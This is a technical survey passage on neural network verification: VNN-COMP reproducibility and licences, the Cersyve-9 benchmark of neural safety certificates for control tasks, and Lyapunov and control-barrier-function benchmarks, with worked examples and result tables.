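PyRAT ran on the m5 in 2025 and on the g5 in 2026. The number of instances it solved rose from 40 to 163 of 194 on NN4Sys and from 86 to 119 of 200 on CIFAR-100. Its developers had also changed the program, so the new hardware may account for only part of the improvement. The switch to the g5 may also have weakened PyRAT's guarantee, because its developers now claim floating-point soundness only for calculations on the CPU, and they use the GPU for large networks.

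### Start-up time and settings

A fair rerun also has to allow for each tool's start-up time. The organizers measure it on trivial networks and adjust the time limits accordingly. The limit for safeNLP is 20 seconds, and NNV took 14.2 seconds to start in 2025, so rerunning the benchmark without the adjustment would leave NNV less than six seconds to work on each instance. CORA's start-up time fell from 10.9 seconds in 2025 to 1.0 seconds in 2026 on the same type of machine.

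The choice of settings is harder to standardize. VNN-COMP asks developers for scripts that install the verifier, prepare each instance and run the verifier on it. Developers already know the benchmarks and can use different settings for each. NNV's team, for example, changes its sequence of methods from benchmark to benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team keeps a separate version of its program for reproducing competition results and tells users to use the main version for everything else.

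NeuralSAT's developers say that their verifier, which came second in 2025, works without such tuning. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both list less tuning as an aim for future competitions.

### Licences

Many of the verifiers depend on software that is not free for everyone. In 2026, this included all of the top seven:

| Place | Verifier | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
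| 2 | Vibecheck | Gurobi |
| 3 | PyRAT | Closed source, free for academic research |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Gurobi |
| 5 | NNV | MATLAB |
| 6 | CORA | MATLAB |
| 7 | Bright | Gurobi |

The entries for Vibecheck and Bright come from their developers' descriptions because Ladner and colleagues' summary table lists no licence for either. The highest-ranked verifier that needed no such licence was n2v, which came eighth. It is an open-source successor to NNV from the same group, written in Python instead of MATLAB.

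A verifier may still run when a solver licence is missing, which can make a change of solver harder to notice. According to NNV's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP*, the verifier tries Gurobi first, then the free solver GLPK, and finally MATLAB's own solver. Someone without a Gurobi licence may therefore run the same version of NNV with a different solver, and get different running times or time out on some instances.

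PyRAT is closed source, so outsiders with a licence can repeat its runs but cannot inspect the code to see whether its proofs are sound. They have to rely on tests such as SoundnessBench or on proofs that a separate program can check.

### What outsiders can rerun

Despite these obstacles, the competition is unusually open. The organizers publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts, along with the exact commit for almost every entrant. For α,β-CROWN, they link to the special competition version instead. These records are useful only if developers keep them up to date.

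In 2025, anyone could create an account on the VNN-COMP website and submit a verifier or a benchmark. The organizers paid for the cloud machines, and their costs rose as the competition grew. In 2026, they released the evaluation platform so that teams could test their programs on their own servers before submitting them. The platform runs the same steps as the official evaluation inside a Docker container, which packages a program with the software it needs.

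A container reproduces the software but not the hardware. Most answers should stay the same on another machine, but those reached close to the time limit may change. On one ACAS Xu instance in 2026, ACT needed 99.3 of the 116 seconds allowed, so it would have timed out on a machine 20 per cent slower.

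## Cersyve-9, nine safe-control tasks for neural certificates

Cersyve-9 is a benchmark for neural safety certificates, networks that mark out a system's safe region. Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon University built it from nine control tasks, ranging from a sliding mass to a four-legged robot. It includes a small trained certificate for each task and tools for training new ones. VNN-COMP uses a smaller version under the name Cersyve.

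### Why earlier benchmarks did not fit

A certificate has to be correct over the whole state space, while image benchmarks and most ACAS Xu properties cover only small parts of the input space. Verifying many small neighbourhoods would not be enough for a certificate, because the system can move from a checked state to an unchecked one in a single time step.

The benchmark also has to model how the system moves and what its controller does, because a verifier can't determine from the certificate alone whether the system stays inside the safe region. In each benchmark that Yang and colleagues considered, the verifier checked a single network. Cersyve keeps that format by merging the certificate, the dynamics and the controller into one network, so the verifier receives an ordinary open-loop instance even though the property concerns a closed loop.

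### Two conditions that give safety for all time

Let x be the system's current state and f(x) its state one time step later under a fixed controller. A state x satisfies the safety constraint when h(x) ≤ 0, where h is the constraint function. For a robot that must stay at least one metre from an obstacle, h(x) could be 1 minus the distance in metres.

The certificate V is another function of the state, and its safe region consists of all states with V(x) ≤ 0. The region is valid if two conditions hold for every state x:

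1. If V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
2. If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0.

The first condition keeps unacceptable states out of the region. The second is forward invariance. Suppose the system starts at a state x₀ with V(x₀) ≤ 0. The second condition implies that V(x₁) ≤ 0 at the next state x₁, then that V(x₂) ≤ 0, and so on for every later step. The first condition then implies that h ≤ 0 at every step. Checking these two conditions over a single time step therefore establishes safety at all later steps without an infinitely long simulation.

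The argument assumes that the verifier has covered every next state, but the verifier checks the two conditions only inside a bounded box of states. A vehicle driving away from an obstacle can leave that box, and the conditions do not cover what happens afterwards. A full safety argument has to deal with such exits separately.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi value function

The certificates in Cersyve-9 approximate a function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, a method for working out from which states a system can stay safe. For a fixed controller, the value of a state is the worst constraint value on the path that starts there:

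V(x₀) = the maximum of h(x₀), h(x₁), h(x₂), …

If this maximum is at most zero, the system never violates the constraint. The states with V(x) ≤ 0 are therefore all the states that are safe under this controller, so no valid region can be larger. The function also satisfies a simple equation, because the worst value from now on is either the current one or the worst value from the next step on:

V(x) = max{h(x), V(f(x))}.

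Traditional methods solve the equation by dividing the state space into a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a system with two dimensions needs 10,000 points and one with six needs 10¹². Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the solution by sampling states and reducing the difference between the two sides of the equation. The network is never exactly right, so a state to which it assigns a slightly negative value may be unsafe.

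There is also a systematic error. Repeated updates based on the original equation may not converge, so the training uses a discounted version:

V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ max{h(x), V(f(x))},

with γ = 0.9. Suppose a state a has h(a) = −1, and the system moves from a to a state b with h(b) = 0.05 and stays there. The true value of a is 0.05, so a is unsafe. The discounted value of b is also 0.05, but that of a is 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.055. Even a perfect solution of the discounted equation would mark a as safe one step before a violation.

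Yang and colleagues verify only the two conditions above, which are enough for safety. They do not try to prove that a network solves the original equation, which they consider almost impossible.

### A one-dimensional example

Let the state be a single number x between −2 and 2, and let h(x) = |x| − 1, so the system must stay between −1 and 1. The certificate is V(x) = |x| − c for some number c, so the safe region is the interval from −c to c.

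| c | Next state f(x) | Safe region | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5x | −0.8 to 0.8 | Holds | Holds |
| 1.2 | 0.5x | −1.2 to 1.2 | Fails, e.g. at x = 1.1 | Holds |
| 0.8 | 1.2x | −0.8 to 0.8 | Holds | Fails, e.g. at x = 0.7 |
| −1 | Either | Empty | Holds | Holds |

With f(x) = 0.5x, the system halves its distance from zero at every step, so c = 0.8 gives a valid region. With c = 1.2, the region includes x = 1.1, which violates the constraint. With f(x) = 1.2x, the system moves away from zero, so c = 0.8 no longer works. From x = 0.7 it moves to 0.84, outside the region, and then to 1.008, which violates the constraint.

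In the last row, V(x) = |x| + 1 is always positive, so no state satisfies V(x) ≤ 0 and both conditions hold automatically for any system. A verifier correctly passes this certificate, even though its certified region is empty. A certificate with c = 0.01 also passes for f(x) = 0.5x and is almost as useless. A "verified" result therefore means little unless the size of the certified region is also reported.

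A certified region should be judged against the set of states that are actually safe. With f(x) = 0.5x, every state between −1 and 1 is safe, and c = 0.8 covers 80 per cent of them. With f(x) = 1.2x, only x = 0 is safe, because every other state eventually moves past the limit. A certificate that covers this one state is as good as possible, and a larger region would require a better controller.

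A failure of the second condition does not prove that the system will violate its constraint. For example, with f(x) = 0.5x, every state from 0.5 to 0.8 is safe forever, but the system leaves that interval on its first step, towards zero. Yang and colleagues describe the two conditions as necessary and sufficient, but their own definition does not require a set of safe states to be forward invariant.

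### Turning the conditions into instances

A standard instance has one network and a condition on its outputs, but each certificate condition compares two functions. The solution is to put both functions into one network with two outputs:

- for the first condition, y₁ = V(x) and y₂ = h(x)
- for the second condition, y₁ = V(x) and y₂ = V(f(x))

In both cases, a counterexample is a state at which y₁ is at most zero and y₂ is positive. For the one-dimensional example, the specification reads:

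```
(assert (>= X[0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] 0.0))
(assert (>= Y[1] 0.0))
```

With c = 1.2, the first network gives y₁ = −0.1 and y₂ = 0.1 at x = 1.1, so the verifier returns "sat". With c = 0.8, y₂ is always 0.2 below y₁, so y₂ is negative whenever y₁ is at most zero, and the answer is "unsat".

A verifier can't reach that "unsat" by bounding each output separately over the whole input set. On [−2, 2], y₁ ranges from −0.8 to 1.2 and y₂ from −1 to 1, so each output takes values that the specification allows. Splitting the inputs at −0.9 and 0.9 works because y₂ is at most −0.1 on the middle piece and y₁ is at least 0.1 on the outer pieces. This may be why SuperSimple, the competition's baseline without splitting, proved none of the Cersyve properties.

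The last line of the specification uses ≥ where the definition of a counterexample requires >. Yang and colleagues made this change because mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) does not allow strict inequalities. The change can make a valid certificate fail. For example, with f(x) = 0.5x, the exact Hamilton-Jacobi value function is |x| − 1, whose region contains all the safe states. Both outputs are zero at x = 1, so the search wrongly returns that point as a counterexample. A certificate with c = 0.999 passes. The change cannot make an invalid certificate pass, because it only adds possible counterexamples. Even with a strict inequality, a certificate would need some margin because the MILP solver tolerates small violations of its constraints.

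MILP also requires every part of the merged network to be piecewise linear (made of flat pieces), as a ReLU network is. A linear controller with limits meets this requirement, since −1 + ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1), for example, limits a command u to between −1 and 1. The sines and cosines in a pendulum's motion are not piecewise linear, so Yang's team trained small ReLU networks to approximate nonlinear dynamics and constraints. The proofs apply to these approximations, so a real application would also have to bound their errors.

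The merged networks are small. Each certificate and each dynamics network has two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. The merged network for checking forward invariance contains the certificate twice and the dynamics once, so it has 192 ReLUs plus a few for the controller's limits, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network.

### The nine tasks

| Task | Safety constraint | State dimensions | Control dimensions | Dynamics | Constraint type |
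|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | Keep a moving mass within position limits | 2 | 1 | Linear | Linear |
| Pendulum | Keep a pendulum within an angle range | 2 | 1 | Nonlinear | Linear |
| Unicycle | Avoid a round obstacle | 3 | 2 | Nonlinear | Nonlinear |
| Lane Keep | Limit a car's sideways position and heading | 4 | 1 | Linear | Linear |
| Quadrotor | Limit a drone's height and roll angle | 4 | 2 | Nonlinear | Linear |
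| Cart Pole | Limit a cart's position and the angle of the pole on it | 4 | 1 | Nonlinear | Linear |
| Point Mass | Avoid a round obstacle | 4 | 2 | Nonlinear | Nonlinear |
| Robot Arm | Keep a three-joint arm from reaching a wall | 6 | 3 | Linear | Nonlinear |
| Robot Dog | Avoid an obstacle on the way to a goal | 5 | – | Nonlinear | Nonlinear |

Robot Dog has no control dimension because its dynamics network models the robot and its controller together. That controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The other eight tasks use linear controllers.

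Some of the tasks are simpler than their names suggest. The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane, and its state consists of height, roll angle and their rates of change, with no horizontal position. In Lane Keep, the car drives along a straight road at constant speed.

### Training a certificate until it passes

Training has three stages. Pre-training fits the network to the discounted equation on random states. An extra penalty encourages neighbouring states to activate the same ReLUs, so the finished network has fewer linear pieces and the MILP solver has fewer cases to check.

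The second stage, adversarial training, searches for violations of the two conditions in large batches and trains the network on them. The search is harder than a normal PGD attack because it has to stay inside the certificate's region. If each step moves straight towards a violation, the search gets stuck at the region's boundary, although the remaining counterexamples may lie further along it. The benchmark's search method therefore turns its steps to follow the boundary. On Robot Arm, this method removed all the counterexamples in about 25,000 rounds of training, while a version without the turn still had some left after 100,000.

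When this search stops finding violations, the third stage runs the MILP verifier. Any counterexample the verifier finds goes back into the training data. The process ends when both conditions hold.

Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the region. If x is in the region but violates the constraint, training raises V(x), which removes x from the region. If x is in the region but the next state f(x) is not, training can lower V(f(x)) or raise V(x), and raising V(x) again removes x. Raising V(x) often removes neighbouring states too, including safe ones.

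Yang and colleagues counteract this by adding states back. If a state outside a valid region satisfies the constraint and enters the region on the next step, it is also safe. For example, with f(x) = 0.5x and c = 0.4, x = 0.7 is outside the region but moves to 0.35, which is inside. Training can therefore lower the value at x = 0.7 without making the region invalid. The region is not yet verified during training, so the method can add an unsafe state by mistake, but the final result must still pass verification.

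### Region sizes and verification times

All nine tasks ended with a verified certificate. On an eight-core desktop processor, the last two stages took between half a minute and about 14 minutes per task. The next table shows the share of safe states each region covers, with and without the method that adds states back. It also shows how long the final MILP verification took, with and without the penalty on linear pieces.

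| Task | Safe states covered | Without adding states back | Verification time (s) | Without the penalty (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 94.0% | 89.7% | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Pendulum | 96.2% | 85.6% | 3.9 | 30.0 |
| Unicycle | 91.1% | 67.1% | 11.6 | 2,597.5 |
| Lane Keep | 75.0% | 65.1% | 1.4 | 202.4 |
| Quadrotor | 90.6% | 87.2% | 2.9 | Timeout |
| Cart Pole | 40.4% | 1.4% | 171.5 | Timeout |
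| Point Mass | 59.4% | 18.0% | 48.2 | 1,216.6 |
| Robot Arm | 40.3% | 0.0% | 5.5 | 178.3 |
| Robot Dog | 87.2% | 65.9% | 311.9 | Timeout |

A timeout means that training, including its repeated verifications, took more than two hours.

An empty region, as in the one-dimensional example, is a practical risk. On Robot Arm, training without the method that adds states back produced a certificate that passed both conditions but covered none of the safe states. Cart Pole's certificate covered only 1.4 per cent of them. A table of verified certificates without region sizes would have listed both as successes.

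Region size matters because engineers can use a certificate as a safety filter. The filter lets another controller choose each action as long as the next state stays inside the region, and otherwise switches to the controller that the certificate covers. If the region is very small, the filter almost always overrides the other controller. An empty region provides no guarantee from any state.

The percentages are estimates from random samples, and a sampled state counts as safe if a 100-step simulation from it has no violation. They also become harder to compare as the number of dimensions rises. A scaled-down copy of the full safe set that is 14 per cent narrower in each dimension would cover 40 per cent of the volume in Robot Arm's six dimensions, but 74 per cent in two. Robot Arm's low figure may therefore look worse than it is, although an average over all states does not show whether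 the missing ones matter in practice.

Verification time depends strongly on how the networks were trained. Every certificate has two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, but the penalty made verification more than 200 times faster for Unicycle and about 145 times faster for Lane Keep. The number of state dimensions predicts difficulty poorly. MILP took 5.5 seconds on the six-dimensional Robot Arm, whose dynamics are linear, and 171.5 seconds on the four-dimensional Cart Pole, whose dynamics need an extra network.

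The Robot Dog task also shows the kind of error verification can catch. Tairan He and colleagues, who designed the task, trained a value network in 2024 and used it as a safety filter on a real robot without verifying it. Yang's team found a starting state that this network classified as safe, but the simulated robot violated the constraint after starting there. Their verified network gave a positive value to every state on the same path, which means it classified them all as outside the safe region.

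### The competition's 12 networks

The VNN-COMP version contains only networks and specifications, not the training tools. According to its description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, each of the nine tasks has two models: the certificate straight after pre-training and the same certificate after the later stages. That would be at least 18 networks, but the competition's statistics list 12, with three specifications, 12 instances and a total time limit of 0.3 hours, or about 90 seconds per instance.

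The report does not name the tasks behind the 12 networks, but the results suggest there are three. In each successive group of four instances, the first two have counterexamples and the last two hold. This pattern would fit checking a pre-trained certificate for each of the two conditions, then doing the same for the finished certificate. The three specifications would fit one box of states per task. The running times also support this reading. In each pair that holds, every leading verifier took longer on the second instance, as expected if that instance checks forward invariance, which uses a larger network.

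These are the times in seconds on the six instances that hold, numbered as in the competition's results:

| Instance | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 11.3 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 12.1 | 7.4 | 17.4 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 54.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 11.7 | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 11 | 2.8 | 10.6 | 87.3 | Not solved | Not solved |

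α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT solved all 12 instances. PyRAT and CORA missed only instance 11, which NeuralSAT solved shortly before the time limit. A slightly shorter limit would have put NeuralSAT level with PyRAT and CORA, which matters in a benchmark where one answer is worth 8.3 points.

ACT proved three of the six properties and NNV proved one, while SuperSimple, SobolBox and n2v proved none. Counterexamples were much easier to find. Nine of the 12 verifiers with results, including SuperSimple, SobolBox and n2v, found all six, and α,β-CROWN took about 0.2 seconds for each.

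### Whether plain MILP is the best choice

Yang and colleagues hold that MILP beats newer verifiers on networks this small. They took this view from a 2021 paper on β-CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN, and did not compare verifiers on their own tasks.

In the 2026 results, newer verifiers handled such networks well. α,β-CROWN took 3.0 to 4.2 seconds per pair of properties. PyRAT and CORA, whose descriptions mention zonotopes and splitting but no MILP, proved five of the six properties. PyRAT took 0.5 to 1.6 seconds on the three instances that probably check the first condition.

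However, the results do not show that these verifiers are faster than MILP, because nobody entered a plain MILP verifier. In the original experiments, MILP finished five of the nine tasks in under six seconds on a desktop processor without a graphics card. MILP might do about as well as α,β-CROWN if the competition's three tasks are among those five, but α,β-CROWN is far ahead if they include Cart Pole or Robot Dog, on which MILP took minutes.

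The two approaches also overlap. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can use mixed-integer programming (MILP) on smaller networks, after first computing tight bounds for the solver. Vibecheck also includes MILP. The method that Yang's team recommended may therefore have contributed to both tools' success on Cersyve. The team's own MILP verifier, in turn, uses CROWN to bound each ReLU's input.

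A direct test would be simple because the nine certificates and the original verifier are public. Someone could run MILP and the leading entrants on all nine tasks on the same machine. A fair test would also include certificates trained without the penalty on linear pieces. That penalty reduces the number of cases an MILP solver has to consider, so the published certificates may favour MILP.

### What six dimensions and 12 instances can support

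The competition results are good evidence that several verifiers can prove forward invariance for small ReLU systems within seconds. A single instance separates the top five verifiers, so the results are weak evidence about which of them is best. The benchmark probably has three tasks, too few to show how difficulty grows with the number of dimensions or with nonlinear dynamics.

The instances also do little to test soundness. The six with counterexamples appear to come from pre-trained certificates, which usually have many violations, so most verifiers found one before they needed their proof code. The training process produces better tests. In the original experiments, the MILP verifier rejected a certificate 21 times, 14 of them on Robot Arm, and each time it had found a counterexample that the preceding search had missed. These rejected certificates would complement SoundnessBench because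 their counterexamples are hard to find but arose in training rather than being planted. The designers would first have to exclude any counterexamples that exist only because of the relaxed inequality or the solver's tolerance.

Six dimensions is modest for a control system. A drone that moves freely in space usually needs 12, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate. Seven of the nine tasks have four dimensions or fewer, so the traditional grid method is still practical for them. With 100 points per dimension, a four-dimensional grid has 100 million points, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory. Neural certificates are most useful above four dimensions, and only Robot Dog and Robot Arm are that large.

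More recent work treats scale as the main obstacle. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write that many earlier approaches to verifying controllers either depend on a special structure or scale poorly to higher-dimensional neural systems. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2025), which studies a closely related kind of certificate, identifies verification as the main computational bottleneck and notes that a larger network can represent a larger safe region. Cersyve-9 uses one network size throughout, so its results do not show how much of the missing region a larger certificate could recover or how much longer it would take to verify.

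## Test problems for neural Lyapunov and barrier functions

The certificates in Cersyve-9 cover systems that move in discrete time steps. Engineers often describe a vehicle or robot with differential equations instead, ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x. For such systems, they use Lyapunov functions to prove stability and control barrier functions to prove safety. Neural networks can serve as either, but most researchers who verify these networks have tested their methods on problems they set up themselves.

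### Lyapunov functions

A system is stable at a target state x* if it settles there after a disturbance, as a drone does when it returns to hovering. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory:

V(x*) = 0, and for every other x in the region, V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0.

The gradient ∇V contains the slope of V along each state variable, and its dot product with f(x) is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. In discrete time, the last condition becomes V(f(x)) < V(x), where f(x) is the next state.

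For example, take ẋ = −x + x³ with target 0, and let V(x) = x². The rate of change of V is −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1 but not 0. Every trajectory that starts in the set V < 1 therefore stays in it and approaches the target. Where V > 1, V rises, so the certificate proves stability only on the set V < 1.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows for a controller that has not yet chosen its action. The system is ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control, and the safe region consists of the states with b(x) ≥ 0. (The sign is the opposite of the one in Cersyve-9.) The region must satisfy the safety constraint, and for every state in it some permitted u must satisfy

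∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(b(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(b) = b, then b may fall by at most 10 per second when it equals 10, by 1 per second when it equals 1, and not at all at the boundary.

Whether such a function exists can depend on the limits on the control. Suppose ẋ = x + u, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and x must stay between −1 and 1. The function b(x) = 1 − x² is nonnegative on exactly the permitted states, but it fails because at x = 1 the system drifts outwards at speed 1 and the control can cancel only half of that. The function 0.25 − x² works because at x = 0.5 the control u = −0.5 holds the system still.

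An older kind of certificate treats the controller as fixed. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) requires a function B that is at most zero on a set of starting states, positive on the unsafe states, and not rising wherever B = 0. As stated, these conditions do not quite guarantee safety. If ẋ = 1 and B(x) = x³, the rate of change of B at x = 0 is zero, so the conditions hold for a start at −1 and an unsafe state at 1, even though the system moves straight from one to the other. Requiring B to fall strictly wherever B = 0 rules this out. A trained network is very unlikely to have a gradient of exactly zero there, but a benchmark should still state the condition correctly.

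### Derivatives and kinks

In discrete time, a verifier only has to run the certificate network twice, on the current state and on the next. Continuous time requires the network's gradient, multiplied by the dynamics. For a network with one hidden layer, b(x) = Σ ωⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + rⱼ) + ψ, the gradient is

∇b(x) = Σ ωⱼ σ′(wⱼ · x + rⱼ) wⱼ.

The derivative σ′ of the activation σ is smooth if σ is tanh, but if σ is a ReLU, σ′ jumps from 0 to 1 where the input is zero, and the gradient does not exist at that point. Peruffo and colleagues exclude plain ReLUs for this reason.

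The points without a gradient fill no volume, so it is tempting to ignore them. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in which this goes wrong. The system has two state variables and an unlimited control:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + u, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 5x₂.

The candidate is b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which four ReLUs can represent. The set where b(x) ≥ 0 is a diamond with a corner at (0, 1). At every boundary point where the gradient exists, some control keeps b from falling. Just to the right of the corner, that control must be about −5 or lower, and just to the left it must be about 5 or higher. At the corner itself, x₂ rises at speed 5 whatever u is, so no control can keep the system in the diamond.

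Zhang and colleagues derive a condition for such corners. Where several linear pieces of the network meet, at least one piece must have a control that keeps b from falling and keeps the state within that piece. In the example, the right-hand piece needs u ≤ −5 to keep b from falling but u ≥ 0 to keep x₁ from becoming negative, so the condition correctly fails.

### LSNC-ReLU: stability of a quadrotor

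LSNC-ReLU is the competition's benchmark for Lyapunov functions. Its system is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The six state variables are horizontal position, height, tilt and their rates of change. In the standard model, a quadrotor of mass m with total thrust F accelerates sideways at −(F/m) sin θ and upwards at (F/m) cos θ − g, where θ is the tilt and g is gravitational acceleration.

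The α,β-CROWN team replaced these equations with a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate them. It then trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together with CT-BaB, which uses branch and bound during training. The result contains no sines, cosines or activations other than ReLU, so more verifiers can support it. Ladner and colleagues do not give the exact inequality, but a ReLU-only network fits the discrete-time condition, which needs no gradient.

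Each instance covers a random ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. In the one-dimensional example above, the property holds on the ring 0.2 < V < 0.8. The ring 0.8 < V < 1.2 has a counterexample at x = 1.05, where V is about 1.10 and rising. Leaving out the centre makes verification easier, because V and its change both shrink to zero at the target, and even slightly loose bounds near it would leave the instance undecided. A proof on one ring shows only that V falls there, so a proof of stability needs rings that cover the whole region without gaps, and a separate argument for the centre.

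The rings also make such a small network hard to verify, because a standard input set is a box. The verifier has to search a large box of states while ruling out those whose value of V lies outside the ring.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved the same 80 instances, proving 68 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 12. No other verifier proved any of the properties, though NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight. The benchmark therefore separates α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck from the other verifiers but cannot rank the two against each other.

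### Clipping away what is already proved

Much of the work on such problems goes into splitting the input box. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, reduce that work by reusing bounds that α,β-CROWN has already computed. Suppose the goal is to prove f(x) ≥ 0 for x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, and bound propagation gives

f(x) ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 1.5.

The property already holds wherever the right-hand side is at least zero. The rest of the box is a triangle in one corner, where x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1.5. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ is at most −0.5 there, and by symmetry, so is x₂. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the box to these limits, which leaves one sixteenth of its area.

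"Complete clipping" uses the triangle itself to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. For example, a ReLU with input −x₁ − x₂ − 1.2 is still unstable on the smaller box, where its input ranges from −0.2 to 0.8. On the triangle, the input ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, so the verifier no longer has to split the ReLU.

Zhou and colleagues tested both methods on lsnc, a Lyapunov benchmark from earlier competitions and apparently a predecessor of LSNC-ReLU:

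| Method | Subproblems | Total time (s) | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 142.3 million | 115.3 | 40 |
| Relaxed clipping after each split | 66.4 million | 98.4 | 40 |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million | 84.3 | 40 |

The number of subproblems is a poor substitute for running time. Complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96 per cent but the running time by only 27 per cent, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. It proved no additional properties. On the database benchmark NN4Sys, it halved the number of subproblems but increased the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

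The gain from clipping is much clearer on harder problems. For a 2D quadrotor whose whole region had to be verified, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days, while relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. For a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours. The 80 instances in LSNC-ReLU, by contrast, must fit into six hours, an average of 270 seconds each. A verifier that solves all of its rings cannot necessarily certify a full quadrotor region in minutes.

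Clip-and-Verify is now part of α,β-CROWN, but Zhou and colleagues' results do not show how much it contributed on LSNC-ReLU.

### From the dynamics network to a real drone

As with Cersyve-9's nonlinear tasks, a proof on LSNC-ReLU covers only the network that approximates the dynamics. To carry it over to the original equations, one needs a limit on the difference between the two. Let f̂(x) be the next state according to the network and f(x) the next state according to the equations, and suppose they never differ by more than δ. Suppose also that V changes by at most L times the distance between two states. Then

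V(f(x)) ≤ V(f̂(x)) + Lδ.

If the verifier proves that V falls by more than Lδ at every step of the network model, and not just that V falls, then V also falls under the equations.

For example, suppose L = 5 and δ = 0.002, so Lδ = 0.01, and the verifier proves that V falls by at least 1 per cent per step in the network model. The guaranteed fall is 0.01 × V, which exceeds the possible error of 0.01 only while V is above 1. Under the equations, the drone's state therefore moves towards the set V ≤ 1. Once inside, it stays there, because the next value of V is at most 0.99 + 0.01 = 1. It might never settle at the target, so the guarantee is useful only if every state with V ≤ 1 is close enough to hovering.

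Ladner and colleagues give no such δ for LSNC-ReLU and mention no margin in their description of the specifications. A benchmark could include both. α,β-CROWN can handle sines and cosines, so the designers could use it to verify that the outputs of the equations and the network stay within δ of each other. LinearizeNN already contains checks of this kind for linear approximations of an aircraft controller.

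Wind, a worn rotor or a heavier battery makes a real drone move differently from the model equations, and no verifier can bound that difference from the equations alone. Engineers would have to estimate a bound from flight data or assume one. For a barrier function in continuous time, if the true rate of change of the state differs from the model's by at most ε, the barrier inequality must hold with a margin of at least ε times the length of the barrier function's gradient.

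Another gap is that the guarantee in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler and colleagues, 2023) assumes a controller that updates continuously, which no computer can do. In the paper's navigation task, a robot can travel at one unit per second in each direction, so with ten updates per second it can move a tenth of a unit before the controller reacts. The robot never hit an obstacle in runs that used the barrier function as a safety filter, but the paper describes the gap as an open question.

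### Three ways to verify a barrier function

Zhang and colleagues' method relies on the flat pieces that make up a ReLU network. It divides the state space into small boxes, keeps those that might contain part of the boundary b(x) = 0, lists the combinations of active ReLUs that can occur there, and checks each flat piece and each place where pieces meet. They compared the method with two SMT solvers, dReal and Z3.

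| System | State dimensions | Neurons per hidden layer | Time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a standard polynomial system | 2 | 10 to 1,024 | 0.3 s to 10 min | Solved the three smallest networks in under 8 s, over 3 h on the rest |
| Aircraft avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 16 to 128 | 7 s to 3.3 h | Over 6 h |
| Spacecraft approaching another | 6 | 8 to 32 | 1.5 min to 3.9 h | Not directly applicable |
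| hi-ord₈, a test of scaling | 8 | 8 or 16 | 4 to 35 s | Over 3 h |

On the smallest one-layer network, with 20 neurons, dReal was slightly faster, taking 0.36 seconds against the new method's 0.43. The new method becomes faster only as networks grow. Its bottleneck is listing the active ReLUs, which took 11,730 seconds on the slowest aircraft network, compared with 18 seconds for the safety checks.

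Wang and colleagues put the verifier inside the training loop. The verifier splits the state space into boxes and computes separate intervals for the network's value, its gradient and the dynamics on each box. If the worst combination of these intervals satisfies the barrier inequality, the box passes; otherwise the verifier splits it again. Boxes that still fail at the minimum size supply new training data, and training continues until every box passes. The method is incomplete, so a failure does not prove that the certificate is invalid.

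Wang and colleagues tested an inverted pendulum with two state dimensions and a robot with four that moved among obstacles. The pendulum's certificate had one layer of 36 tanh neurons, and the robot's had two layers of 256. On the pendulum, training and verification together took 1,214 seconds. A version with an SMT solver in the loop stopped without success after 5,312 seconds, when it reached the maximum number of iterations. Individual checks took about as long with the new verifier (16.2 seconds) as with the SMT solver (14.7 seconds). But generating each counterexample took 0.004 seconds with the new method and 1.34 with the SMT solver, so each round produced far more training data. They report no times for the robot, which would have been the better test of scaling.

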